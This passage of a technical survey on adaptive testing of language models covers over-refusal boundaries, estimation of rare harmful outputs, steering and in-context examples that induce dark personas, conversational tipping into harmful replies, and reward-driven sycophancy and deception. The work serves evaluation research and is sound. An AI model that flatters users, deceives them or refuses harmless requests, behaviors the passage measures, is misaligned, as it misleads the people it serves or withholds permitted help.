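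Under the formula, a judge's systematic errors generally shift the log-odds by an amount that depends on the true rate. The same judge raises the log-odds by 0.41 at a true rate of 50% and by 1.62 at 10%, but lowers them by 0.54 at 90%, so weak and strong models appear closer together than they are. Wang and colleagues instead expect these errors to shift the whole scale by a constant, which would leave comparisons between models intact. They mention checking their judge against human labels but give no figures.

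Judge errors can also make a model seem worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of 2.56. If the judge misses 10% of refusals and mistakes 30% of other answers for refusals, the measured rates become 84% and 36%, and the measured d′ falls to 1.35. Zhang and colleagues checked for such problems with a second judge, which agreed with the first on 95.3% of answers and gave nearly the same threshold shifts. But two language models can make the same mistake, so human labels are a better check. Gupta and Tanwisuth had one person relabel 105 answers using their six categories, and the person's labels matched the automated ones on only 68.6% of the answers.

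Researchers can correct the judged rates by having people label a sample of answers and estimating s and t from it. For a boundary search, the sample should include answers to prompts on which the model is evenly split. Those answers may be harder to label than clear refusals, and error rates estimated from easy examples would then be too low.

The composer can introduce a different kind of error by changing what a request means. Wang and colleagues told it to keep harmless requests harmless, but a question about kitchen knives is not quite the same once it demands a "lethal edge". Their instructions to the judge describe the rewritten requests as having "ambiguous intent". Refusing the new text may then be reasonable, in which case counting the refusal as over-refusal would be a mistake. The prompts and their difficulties also depend on which composer is used. Instruction following avoids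 both problems, because its prompts come from fixed templates and ordinary code checks the answers.

### Evenly split prompts without a boundary line

Dynamic Boundary Evaluation gives each model a position on a scale and up to about 50 evenly split prompts on many topics. These prompts don't form a boundary in the sense of the earlier sections, because there are no settings to test between two saved prompts, such as one about knives and one about a tick on a dog. The search may also have missed whole groups of requests that the model wrongly refuses.

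An experimenter can measure a prompt's difficulty by testing it but can't set that difficulty directly. Two prompts with the same difficulty may also be hard for unrelated reasons, one because of its vocabulary and the other because of its urgency. A developer can't identify these causes by counting which modifications appear most often among the saved prompts, because the search favors modifications that worked earlier and the counts partly reflect that bias.

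A small follow-up experiment could help identify what tips the model. For the knife question, an experimenter could test the plain version, one with alarming keywords, one with jargon, and one with both. With 40 answers per version, the 160 answers would show whether one modification is enough to tip the model or whether it takes both. Repeating the experiment over many questions would show whether the effect is general. Wang and colleagues did not do this, but their prompts would make good starting points because a change in either direction is easiest to see when the model is evenly split. Predicting the result for an untested prompt requires a surrogate model that works on the text itself.

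## Large prompt collections: predicting where failures lie and how rare they are

A surrogate model predicts the result at an untested setting from results at nearby ones, so a search over prompts needs a measure of how near two prompts are. Researchers usually use text embeddings. A neural network turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers that gives the text a position in a high-dimensional space, and texts on similar subjects mostly end up close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. If every vector has length 1, the distance d between two texts follows from d² = 2(1 − similarity), and a Gaussian process can use d as it would use a distance in temperature or composition.

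### Close in wording, far apart in behavior

In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) took an instruction to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness and compared it to the same instruction beginning "Administer". Their similarity was 0.96, which makes d = 0.28. In a Gaussian process with a length l of 0.5, the correlation between the two prompts would be 0.85. If a model complied with one prompt 95% of the time, the surrogate would raise its predicted compliance rate for the other from 50% to 88%, though a careful model might well refuse that other prompt.

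Frias also audited a deployed check meant to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction no longer matched the original. It missed all 56 edits that changed the meaning. In an example from *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), an embedding model rated a sentence closer to its negation (0.95) than to a paraphrase (0.89). Much of this error comes from shared words, because a reversal often changes one word and a paraphrase changes most of them. When Frias matched reversals and paraphrases for word overlap, the best two of nine embedding setups rated the paraphrase closer 79–90% of the time, though the test had only ten pairs of each kind per task.

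Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that ordinary rewrites that kept a request's meaning could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A better embedding would not make these changes easier to predict, because it would place such rewrites even closer together.

An experimenter can instead build axes by hand. *AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) described test scenes for an aircraft detector by five categories, such as season and cloud cover, which gave 1,440 combinations. In a simpler test on colored digits, its search did much better when the failures shared a digit or a color than when they were scattered at random. Hand-built axes also leave out any cause of failure the experimenter didn't think of.

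### Learning the correlations from earlier models

Correlations between prompts can come from earlier models' results as well as from text. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses these results, scoring each answer 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The surrogate's starting guess for a prompt is the share of earlier models that failed it, and two prompts are correlated if the same models tended to fail both.

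Suppose four earlier models have answered three questions, and a new model answers question A. If we treat its answer as exact, the guesses change as follows.

| Question | Earlier models that failed | Starting guess | Guess if the new model fails A | Guess if it passes A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 1, 2 and 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| C | 4 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

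Both earlier models that failed A also failed B, while only one of the two that passed A failed B. The surrogate therefore learns about B and C from earlier results, without comparing the prompts' wording. When a prompt has no earlier results, ProEval uses text embeddings, which it can tune so that prompts with similar results have similar embeddings.

To estimate the overall failure rate, ProEval's acquisition rule picks the prompt whose answer would most reduce uncertainty about the average over all prompts, which in the example is A. Earlier models that failed A failed two of the three questions, and the others failed one, so the result on A determines the average. Testing B or C would remove only a third of the average's variance, because those two questions always had opposite results and their effects on the average cancel out.

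This calculation uses the correlations but not the new model's answers, so ProEval can pick every prompt before the new model answers any. The estimation rule is therefore a fixed design, tailored to the collection using earlier results, rather than an adaptive one.

### Finding failures and drawing a boundary

ProEval's second rule for finding failures, unlike its first, uses the answers to choose prompts. The failure region contains the prompts whose failure score is at least λ. The probability that a prompt lies in it is Φ((μ − λ)/σ), which is the level-set posterior from the perception experiments with the sign reversed. The rule keeps prompts with μ + βσ ≥ λ and tests the one with the largest variance σ². With β = 0, it keeps prompts with at least a 50% probability of lying in the failure region. The table compares it with the straddle rule for λ = 0.5.

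| Prompt | μ | σ | Probability of lying in the failure region | Failure-finding score | Straddle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.45 | 0.30 | 43% | 0 | 0.538 |
| Q | 0.70 | 0.20 | 84% | 0.04 | 0.192 |
| R | 0.95 | 0.10 | over 99% | 0.01 | −0.254 |

The straddle rule picks P because testing it would reveal the most about where the boundary lies. The failure-finding rule excludes P, which is more likely than not to be harmless, and picks Q. It would also choose R, an almost certain failure, over P. The estimation rule does not use μ and could pick any of the three, depending on how many other prompts each is correlated with.

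### What ProEval saved

Huang and colleagues tested 16 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2, on nine datasets of 700 to 2,000 prompts each. Five datasets covered mathematics, reasoning, law and questions about images. In the other four, which concerned safety, the models rated content, and a failure meant disagreeing with human raters. None of the nine measured whether a model refused, flattered or deceived.

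For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Huang and colleagues report how far each method's estimate lay from the true failure rate after testing 1% of the prompts, or 7 to 20 answers. Averaged over the nine datasets, the errors in percentage points come to:

| Source of the correlations | Prompts chosen at random | Prompts chosen by ProEval's rule |
|---|---|---|
| None (share of failures in the sample) | 6.7 | – |
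| Earlier models' scores | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Tuned text embeddings | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| Untuned text embeddings | 9.2 | 10.6 |

Using earlier models' scores accounts for 4.0 points of the 5.2-point improvement over plain random sampling, and the choice of prompts accounts for the other 1.2. With text embeddings, choosing prompts by the rule increased the average error, although in the tuned case a single dataset accounts for the whole increase. Four baselines that chose prompts with simpler surrogates had average errors between 7.1 and 8.1, no better than random sampling.

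On four datasets, ProEval's estimate came within one percentage point of the truth after a few answers, often only one or two, while the baselines needed 8 to 65 times as many. One or two answers contain very little information, so in those cases most of the estimate came from earlier models' results. Using unsuitable earlier models increased the error by up to 100 times, so ProEval groups models with similar results and gives no estimate if the new model's group has fewer than three members.

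A developer testing a new release has only older models to learn from. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted benchmark scores for 27 models under this restriction. The median error was 9.20 points with one score from the new model, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. A few scores from the new model improved the predictions more than additional older models did.

Text embeddings did better at finding failures. With 100 tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash and untuned embeddings, 48% of the prompts that ProEval chose from a set of reasoning questions were failures, compared with 17% of random ones. On school mathematics, the figures were 30% and 7%. A search for failures can succeed by finding a few clusters of them, whereas an estimate of the average must be accurate across the whole collection. The failures ProEval found were less varied than those from random sampling. The 48% is not an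 estimate of the model's failure rate, because ProEval chose prompts in order to find failures.

ProEval can also have a language model write new questions based on examples of likely failures, with instructions to vary the topic. GPT-5 failed 18.9% of the reasoning questions written this way, compared with 5.1% of those written without the examples.

### Correcting for a biased choice of prompts

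An experimenter can test the prompts most likely to cause failures more often and still get an unbiased average by weighting the results. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts have a failure rate of 30% and the other 900 have a rate of 1%, so the true average is 3.9%. If the experimenter tests 50 prompts from each group, about 15.5% of the tests will be failures. Weighting each group's failure rate by its share of the collection corrects this, since 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 1% = 3.9%. The extra tests of the riskier prompts also make the estimate more precise, because results vary most in that group.

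Active testing works this way with a separate probability for each prompt. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) are more likely to test a prompt if a surrogate predicts a large loss (a penalty for wrong or unsure answers). Their surrogate is a language model that is given a few labeled examples in its prompt and no further training. A model with 7 billion parameters worked as a surrogate for one with 70 billion.

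Across four text-classification datasets, four versions of Llama 2 and budgets of up to 400 labels, this method cut the error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling. Berrada and colleagues measure squared error, which is inversely proportional to the number of tests under random sampling, so random sampling would need about one and a half times as many tests to match the result. The saving is far smaller than ProEval's, but the method needs no earlier models, and its weights keep a poor surrogate from biasing the result.

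A poor surrogate or bad labels can still make the estimate less precise. Active testing did badly on one dataset of film reviews because people had often mislabeled the prompts with a large expected loss. Of the 45 reviews with the largest losses, 75% had the wrong label. A search for surprising refusals would similarly tend to pick out responses that the judge had misclassified.

### Where Gaussian processes stopped scaling

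In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in robots and self-driving software. They paired each target system with a proxy that was easier to test, such as a simulator, and used the proxy's failures to guide tests of the target. On driving scenes described by 384 numbers, a rival method based on a Gaussian process did worse as the budget reached 170 tests. They attribute this to the difficulty of scaling Gaussian processes. Their own surrogate for this task was a neural network that outputs uncertainty estimates.

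The method weights the proxy by how closely its results correlate with the surrogate's predictions for the target. In the driving task the correlation was only about 0.15, so the weight fell toward zero and the proxy helped little. In a task on detecting vehicles in images, the correlation was about 0.5 and the proxy helped more. The same weighting could limit the damage when an earlier language model is a poor proxy for a new one.

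To avoid finding the same failure repeatedly, the method also favors scenes unlike those already tested. It found up to twice as many failures as the baselines did. Like a Gaussian process on text, it assumes that nearby inputs produce similar behavior. Parashar and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation.

### Behaviors too rare to count

Many harmful behaviors never reach a rate of one half on any ordinary prompt, but they still matter at scale. Angell and colleagues point out that a behavior with a probability of one in a million occurs about once a day in a system that answers a million requests a day. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. When it answered each request once, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Some of these may be the judge's mistakes, since a judge that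 wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless.

Direct sampling requires many answers at such rates. With n answers and a true rate P, the expected number of failures is nP and the relative error is about 1/√(nP). If P = 10⁻⁵, reducing the error to 10% takes 100 failures, or 10 million answers. Estimating the rate to within a factor of three about 90% of the time still takes about 400,000 answers, enough to expect four failures. An experimenter who collects only 1,024 answers has a 1% chance of seeing any failure, and can conclude from seeing none only that the rate is probably below 0.3%, a bound about 300 times the true value.

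Angell and colleagues need fewer answers because they sample from an altered copy of the model that fails more often. They change the copy's internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers, then weight each failure by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the copy. This technique, importance sampling, matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate failure probabilities of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers.

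### Amplify, locate, estimate

Importance sampling gives inaccurate estimates if the altered model rarely produces the kinds of failure that the original produces. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) use extrapolation instead. Their main example is a version of the open model Qwen3-8B that they fine-tuned to write programs that compare secret codes safely. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can reveal part of the secret.

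**Amplify.** Fine-tuning made the failure rarer by changing the probability of each next token, the word or word fragment that the model writes next. ALE reverses that change and continues past the original model:

log p_α = log p_M + α(log p_M − log p_N) + constant

Here M is the model before the fine-tuning and N is the model after it. Setting α = −1 gives N, setting α = 0 gives M, and larger values make the failure more common. Suppose the model has only two options for a token, and the unsafe one has a probability of 0.1% in N and 1% in M. That probability rises to 9% at α = 1 and 51% at α = 2. In effect, ALE creates an axis on which a rare behavior has a tipping point.

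The extrapolation works best where the logarithm of the failure rate rises linearly with α, before the rate levels off near 100%. To locate this range without labeling any answers, ALE samples at many values of α and uses the two models' token probabilities to measure how far the answers have drifted from M's. If only the failure rate changed, the drift would level off at −ln q, where q is M's failure rate. Other changes in the answers also add to the drift, so ALE uses it only to choose where to measure the failure rate. In the example, it chose α = 4.5.

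**Estimate.** ALE then collects 1,024 answers at that one value and labels them. In the example, 124 were failures, a rate of 12.1%. The same answers also supply the slope. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers, so the slope of its logarithm equals the average slope of log p_α over the failures. If the slope is s, the estimated rate at another value β is

P(β) = P(4.5) × e^(s(β − 4.5))

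With a slope of 1.5, for instance, the rate would be 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ for M and 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ for N. An error of 0.1 in the slope would change the estimate for N by a factor of 1.7, because the extrapolation covers 5.5 units of α.

Reichherzer and colleagues checked 41 such estimates against large direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. The method could estimate rates of about 10⁻⁵ with roughly 1,000 labeled answers, plus the unlabeled scan. In a related set, direct sampling with 1,024 answers found no failures for 30 of the 49 targets.

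The largest misses were on longer pieces of code, where one estimate was eight times too low and another five times too high. Importance sampling on the same answers did better when the amplified model produced nearly all the target's forms of failure, but otherwise it could be off by much more, in one case by a factor of 77. An auditor can't tell in advance which case applies, because checking requires a large sample of the target's own failures.

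*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found that the ranking of such methods depends on how one measures the resources they use. For example, on the short code tests, ALE used 14,300 labeled answers in total, compared with 56,100 for importance sampling with a labeled pilot. With unlabeled answers included, the totals were 50,200 for ALE and 56,100 for importance sampling. ALE therefore saves a lot when people or expensive judges label the answers, but little when a simple program does, as in these tests.

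Reichherzer and colleagues tested only Qwen3-8B, with fixed prompts and short code. The method requires the token probabilities of both versions of a model, so outsiders can't apply it to a commercial model. Nobody has shown that the straight-line stretch exists for behaviors such as deception, which can take many more forms than an unsafe comparison.

### Rare failures across many prompts

ALE estimates how often a model fails on a given prompt. A developer may also want to know what share of all prompts cause a failure, which depends on which prompts count and how common each is. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that searches for failures lose this information because they favor prompts that cause failures.

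Subset simulation, a method from structural engineering, searches for failures and estimates their probability. Eshra and colleagues use it to study extremely long answers. They test random prompts and keep the fraction with the longest answers, say a tenth. They then make small changes to these prompts, accepting a change only if the new answer is still above the length cutoff for that group, and repeat the process with a higher cutoff. The changes follow rules that preserve the original distribution of prompts above the cutoff. If four rounds each keep a tenth of the prompts and a tenth of the final prompts exceed the target length, the estimated probability is 0.1⁵ = 10⁻⁵. The method is adaptive because each round's results determine the next cutoff.

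*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that subset simulation at that rate needs roughly 100,000 tests, compared with 10 million for direct sampling. Eshra and colleagues obtained estimates with as few as 200 tests, using only the models' answers, which allowed them to include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But their prompts are randomly generated strings of tokens, so the probabilities are useful for comparing models but don't predict how often real users would see the behavior.

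The method also needs a graded measure, such as length, because a yes-or-no label doesn't show whether one harmless answer is closer to harmful than another. Wang and colleagues address this by using a safety classifier's internal activity to score how close a conversation is to known failures. Like text embeddings, these scores are useful only if closeness in the chosen space reflects closeness in behavior.

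## Examples in context and steering: predicting a switch from a formula

The searches in earlier sections learn the shape of the boundary from tests. If a formula gives the shape, a search only has to estimate the few numbers in it. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a formula for two ways of pushing a language model toward a persona, a consistent character such as a narcissist. One is to put examples of the persona's answers in the prompt, and the other is steering, which changes the model's internal activations while it runs.

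### Two ways to induce a persona

In each example, the user asks whether the model would make a certain statement, and the assistant answers yes or no as the persona would. After N such examples, the model gets a new question of the same kind. The behavior rate is the probability that it gives the persona's answer, which is yes for half the questions and no for the other half. Bigelow and colleagues read this rate directly from the probabilities the model assigns to the two words, so they needed neither a judge nor repeated answers to the same prompt.

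Activations are the long lists of numbers that represent the text at each layer of a model. To find a steering direction, the researchers average the activations recorded after answers that fit the persona and subtract the average for answers that don't. They then add m times this difference to the activations at one layer while the model runs. A positive m pushes the model toward the persona, and a negative m pushes it away. Steering requires access to the model's internals, whereas any user can add examples to a prompt.

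### A formula with four parameters

The formula claims that examples and steering each add to the log-odds of the persona's answer:

log(p/(1−p)) = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

- p is the behavior rate, N the number of examples and m the steering strength.
- b is the log-odds with no examples and no steering. It is well below zero for a persona that the model rarely shows.
- a is the amount that one unit of steering adds.
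- γ sets the size of the examples' effect.
- α sets how quickly further examples lose their effect.

The sum comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the initial odds of a hypothesis by the strength of the evidence. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. In this account, steering changes the initial odds and the examples supply the evidence. If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to N. Earlier studies found that later examples add less, so Bigelow and colleagues assume that the nth example adds an amount proportional to n^(−α). The total for N examples is then roughly proportional to N^(1−α).

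The steering term rests on the assumption that the model represents the persona along a straight line in its activations. Each step along that line then changes the log-odds by the same amount, whatever the prompt.

At a behavior rate of 50%, the log-odds are zero. Solving for N gives the crossover, the number of examples at which the persona's answer becomes the more probable one:

N* = (−(b + a·m)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

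This example uses the invented parameters b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5. The exponent 1/(1−α) is 2, so N* = ((6 − 2m)/1.5)².

| Steering strength m | Rate with no examples | Crossover N* |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.03% | 28.4 |
| 0 | 0.25% | 16 |
| 1 | 1.8% | 7.1 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 50% | 0 |

Steering shifts the log-odds, so it changes the rate most when the rate is near the middle of its range. With nine examples, steering at m = 1 raises the rate from 18% to 62%, but with no examples it raises the rate by less than two percentage points.

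The formula also gives the tipping point for other thresholds. A rate of 1% corresponds to log-odds of −4.6, which this imaginary model passes at the first example, long before the crossover at 16 examples.

### How well it predicted unseen settings

Bigelow and colleagues tested five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. They used a fixed grid rather than an adaptive search. For each model and persona, the grid combined 29 steering strengths with 25 example counts from 0 to 128, giving 725 settings. They averaged results over 100 random sequences of examples at each setting, or 72,500 sequences per model and persona.

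To test the formula, they removed three neighboring steering strengths at a time, fitted the four parameters to the remaining data and predicted the rates at the removed strengths. The table shows the correlations between the predicted and measured rates.

| Model | Behavior rates | Crossovers N* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
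| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | – |

The correlation for rates was 0.87 on traits the model already tends to show, such as an interest in science. It was 0.96 on a task without personas, in which the model had to learn swapped labels for financial news.

These results support the formula's shape, but the test was fairly easy. Most of the missing steering strengths lay between strengths in the fit, and every number of examples appeared in the fit. The test therefore doesn't show whether a formula fitted to short prompts can predict what happens in much longer ones. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the predicted crossovers are accurate, since predictions that were all twice the true value would still have a correlation of 1. And each prediction used data from about 650 other settings, so the experiment doesn't show how well the formula works with only a few tests.

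### Where steering stops working

With very strong steering, the measured rate moved toward 50% and stayed there even when the prompt contained many examples. This happened at different strengths for different personas. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) offer an explanation in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. They prove that as steering grows without limit, a model's output stops depending on the prompt, because the added vector outweighs everything else. The model then answers yes with some fixed probability q, regardless of the question. Since yes is the persona's answer to half the questions, the average rate is ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½ for any q.

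An experimenter searching for the 50% point could mistake this breakdown for a tipping point. One way to tell them apart is to look separately at the questions where the persona says yes and those where it says no. At a real crossover the rate is likely to be near 50% on both, while a model that has broken down may say yes to nearly everything. Adding examples should also raise the rate at a real crossover. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend first finding the strength at which output degenerates, then searching only below it. Across 11 models, they found mostly S-shaped responses to steering, with some exceptions where the model drifted into producing punctuation.

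The assumption that steering adds the same amount for every prompt is also doubtful. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that this steering method shifts behavior the wrong way on many inputs. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over 100 sequences, which can hide such reversals. Their formula may therefore predict the average crossover well but still be wrong for a particular prompt. On some models, including phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

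Before using a steering vector as an axis, an experimenter can check whether the pairs of answers used to build it all point in similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering is more reliable when they do. The vector may also change more than the intended behavior. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a model toward sadness also affected how strongly it registered anger.

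### Why a formula needs fewer tests

If the rates are exact and the formula is right, four tests are enough to determine the whole boundary. In the invented example, they would go as follows:

1. With no examples and no steering, the log-odds are −6, so b = −6.
2. With m = 1 and no examples, they are −4, so a = 2.
3. With 4 examples and no steering, they are −3, so the examples have added 3.
4. With 16 examples and no steering, they are 0, so the examples have added 6.

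Four times as many examples doubled the effect, so 4^(1−α) = 2 and α = 0.5. Then γ = 3/√4 = 1.5. The formula now gives the crossover at every steering strength. A Gaussian process fitted to the same four results would give almost no information about m = −2, which lies outside the tested range.

If the experimenter has to sample answers, the first two tests are poor choices because 40 answers can't measure rates of 0.25% and 1.8% accurately. An adaptive search can instead pick the test that best separates the parameter values that are still plausible. Suppose earlier tests have established a, b and the unsteered crossover at 16 examples, but two versions of the formula remain equally plausible. In one, later examples add less (α = 0.5, γ = 1.5), and in the other, every example counts equally (α = 0, γ = 0.375).

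| Next test | Rate if later examples add less | Rate if all count equally | Information per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 examples, m = 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 4 examples, m = 0 | 4.7% | 1.1% | 0.009 bits |
| 4 examples, m = 2 | 73% | 38% | 0.093 bits |

The last column is the average reduction in uncertainty, measured as entropy, about which version is right. A test at the known crossover gives no information about this, because both versions predict the same rate there. One answer from the steered test gives about as much information as ten from the unsteered test with 4 examples. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues call this measure expected information gain and describe it as the dominant criterion in many fields (*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, 2022).

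One method for testing eyesight already works this way. It assumes a formula for how sensitivity to contrast depends on the fineness of a pattern, and chooses each image to help estimate the formula's parameters. *Measuring the Contrast Sensitivity Function in Non-Neovascular and Neovascular Age-Related Macular Degeneration* reports that the method reduced the number of trials from several hundred to several dozen, which take two to five minutes per eye. *Efficient Characterization and Classification of Contrast Sensitivity Functions in Aging* found that the method's curves after 50, 100 and 300 trials largely overlapped with each other and with those from another method.

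### A confidently wrong boundary

The same economy is dangerous if the formula is wrong. Suppose that steering also changes how much each example counts, so that the true log-odds in the invented example are

−6 + 2m + (1.5 − 0.25m)√N

The extra term disappears when either m or N is zero. All four tests above had m = 0 or N = 0, so their results would not change and the original formula would still fit them perfectly. But at m = −2, the original formula would predict a crossover at 44 examples, while the true one is at 25. Collecting more answers at the same four settings would only make the wrong prediction look more certain. The theoretical phase diagram that introduced errors into CAMEO's map posed a similar risk.

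Sloman and colleagues showed the problem in simulations. Adaptive tests reduced prediction error faster than random tests when the assumed formula was right, but led to worse predictions when the formula was a straight line and the data came from a curve. The same happened in simulated choices between gambles when the assumed theory of decision-making differed from the one that generated the choices. The error generally grew with the gap between the assumed and true models.

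The experimenter can check for this problem by predicting the rate at a few settings that the fit did not use, including combinations far from the earlier tests, and then testing them. In the invented example, the experimenter could collect 40 answers at the predicted crossover, m = −2 and 44 examples. The formula predicts about 20 persona answers there, but the true rate is 96%, so about 38 would appear. Chance would rarely account for a difference of more than six or seven answers. If several checks in one region miss in the same direction, the formula has the wrong shape there.

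Among other remedies, Sloman and colleagues suggest adding exploratory tests or assuming more noise than the data seem to contain. In their straight-line simulations, assuming ten times as much noise removed the disadvantage of adaptive testing, but assuming more noise also weakens the conclusions from a given number of tests.

One compromise is to keep only the part of the formula that seems safe. *A Semi-parametric Model for Decision Making in High-Dimensional Sensory Discrimination Tasks* (Keeley, Letham and colleagues, 2023) models the effect of a stimulus's strength with a standard curve, and uses Gaussian processes to model how the curve's parameters vary with everything else. This method needed much less data than the alternatives it was compared with. For a language model, the curve could describe the effect of examples, while a Gaussian process learned how the curve's starting point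 and slope change with steering. That would allow for the extra term above without specifying it in advance. *Adaptive Nonparametric Psychophysics* (Owen, Browder and colleagues, 2021) also avoids assuming how a stimulus's intensity interacts with its other properties.

*Estimating psychometric functions from adaptive designs* (2022) found that adaptive testing biases the estimated slope of the curve when there are few tests, even if the formula is right. A short adaptive search may therefore give a misleading estimate of how abruptly a model's behavior changes.

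### A formula for shifts within a conversation

*Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) presents a formula intended to predict when a model's output will turn from desirable to undesirable as a conversation continues. The formula is derived from attention, the operation a model uses to combine information from earlier text, and unlike the persona formula, it uses no parameters fitted to observed behavior. It represents desirable output by a vector B, the average of the model's activations for six phrases such as "The Earth is round". A vector D represents undesirable output in the same way.

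In a simplified model, attention forms a weighted average of the conversation so far, and the next piece of output comes from whichever group has the larger dot product with that average. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so it is large when both are long and point the same way. If P₁, P₂ and so on are the vectors for the conversation so far, the output shifts after n* desirable pieces, where

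n* = Σ (Pᵢ·B − Pᵢ·D)e^(Pᵢ·B/T) / ((B·D − B·B)e^(B·B/T))

rounded up to a whole number. T is a constant that comes from the way attention scales its dot products. The numerator is the lead that the conversation gives to desirable output. If it is negative, the shift is immediate. The denominator is the amount of that lead that each desirable piece uses up. Desirable output can use up its own lead only if B·D is greater than B·B, which requires D to be the longer vector. Otherwise each desirable piece adds to the lead, and the shift never comes.

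Johnson and Huo illustrate this with two-dimensional vectors: A = (0.4, −0.3) for a neutral question, B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5). With T = 1, each A adds 0.151 to the lead and each desirable piece removes 0.152, so a conversation with two A's shifts after two desirable pieces. Adding two remarks with the vector (0.2, 0.2), which is closer to D, reduces the lead to 0.021, and the shift comes after one desirable piece. Adding two remarks with the vector (−0.2, −0.2) instead delays the shift until after the fourth piece.

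### How far the evidence reaches

Johnson and Huo first tested six small models with 124 to 410 million parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families. They asked each one whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. The formula correctly predicted whether the shift would be immediate or delayed in 16 of the 18 cases. Always guessing "immediate" would have been correct in 13. In *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026), they added the 12-billion-parameter Pythia-12B and reported 19 correct predictions out of 21. They compared that result with a 50% chance rate, which is easier to beat than always guessing "immediate".

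Part of the agreement may also come from the definitions. The method predicts an immediate shift if, after one generated token, the text's vector has at least as large a dot product with D as with B. The first paper's token-level measure records the observed shift at the first token where the same condition holds.

A more independent check labeled whole sentences by their meaning. A language model and a person assigned identical labels, which agreed with the token-level results in 16 of 18 cases. Both disagreements involved negation. "The Earth is not flat" is correct, but its activations resemble those of undesirable text. Sentences that were merely off-topic or garbled also counted as undesirable, and models this small often produce them. The result is therefore weak evidence about when a capable model will give harmful advice.

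The evidence on larger chatbots is indirect, because outsiders can't compute the vectors for commercial models. Johnson and Huo point to 207,443 chatbot replies in conversations with 19 people who reported psychological harm. A reply was more likely to be undesirable when a larger share of the earlier conversation was undesirable (odds ratio 4.7), while the conversation's length made no clear difference. They had published the formula behind this prediction 11 months before the data appeared. But the analysis used message labels rather than the model's activations, and other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. For example, a user may keep returning to a delusion, and the chatbot may keep agreeing.

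Like the persona study, these tests used fixed sets of conditions. An adaptive search could use the predicted n* to choose where in a conversation to test first. It would still have to measure behavior on both sides of that point, because the formula has not yet been shown to locate a delayed shift in a modern chatbot.

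## Incentives and social pressure: where sycophancy and deception set in

Economic theory offers another kind of formula, which predicts behavior from rewards. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Epistemic Traps* to predict where a language model changes from correcting users to flattering them, and from honest to deceptive behavior. They then measured both changes on fixed grids. These grids are a good test case for adaptive design because their axes are probabilities, which an experimenter can set to any value.

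### Rewards for agreeing and correcting

In the sycophancy experiment, a user states a false belief, such as "I think the earth is flat, right?", and the model chooses whether to agree with the user or correct them. It then receives a satisfaction score of 1 or 0. The probability of receiving a 1 is s for agreeing and h for correcting. The prompt includes an instruction to maximize the score and a record of the last ten exchanges, but not the two probabilities.

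Xu and colleagues tried ten values of each probability, which gave 100 settings, and did ten runs of 50 rounds at each setting. One map therefore takes 1,000 runs and 50,000 choices. The behavior rate is how often the model agrees in the last ten rounds, and the flip rate is how often it switches between the two actions during those rounds.

The study covered six models from four developers: Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. Counting all repetitions and the deception experiment, it included more than 30,000 runs and 1.5 million choices.

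### Four predicted regimes

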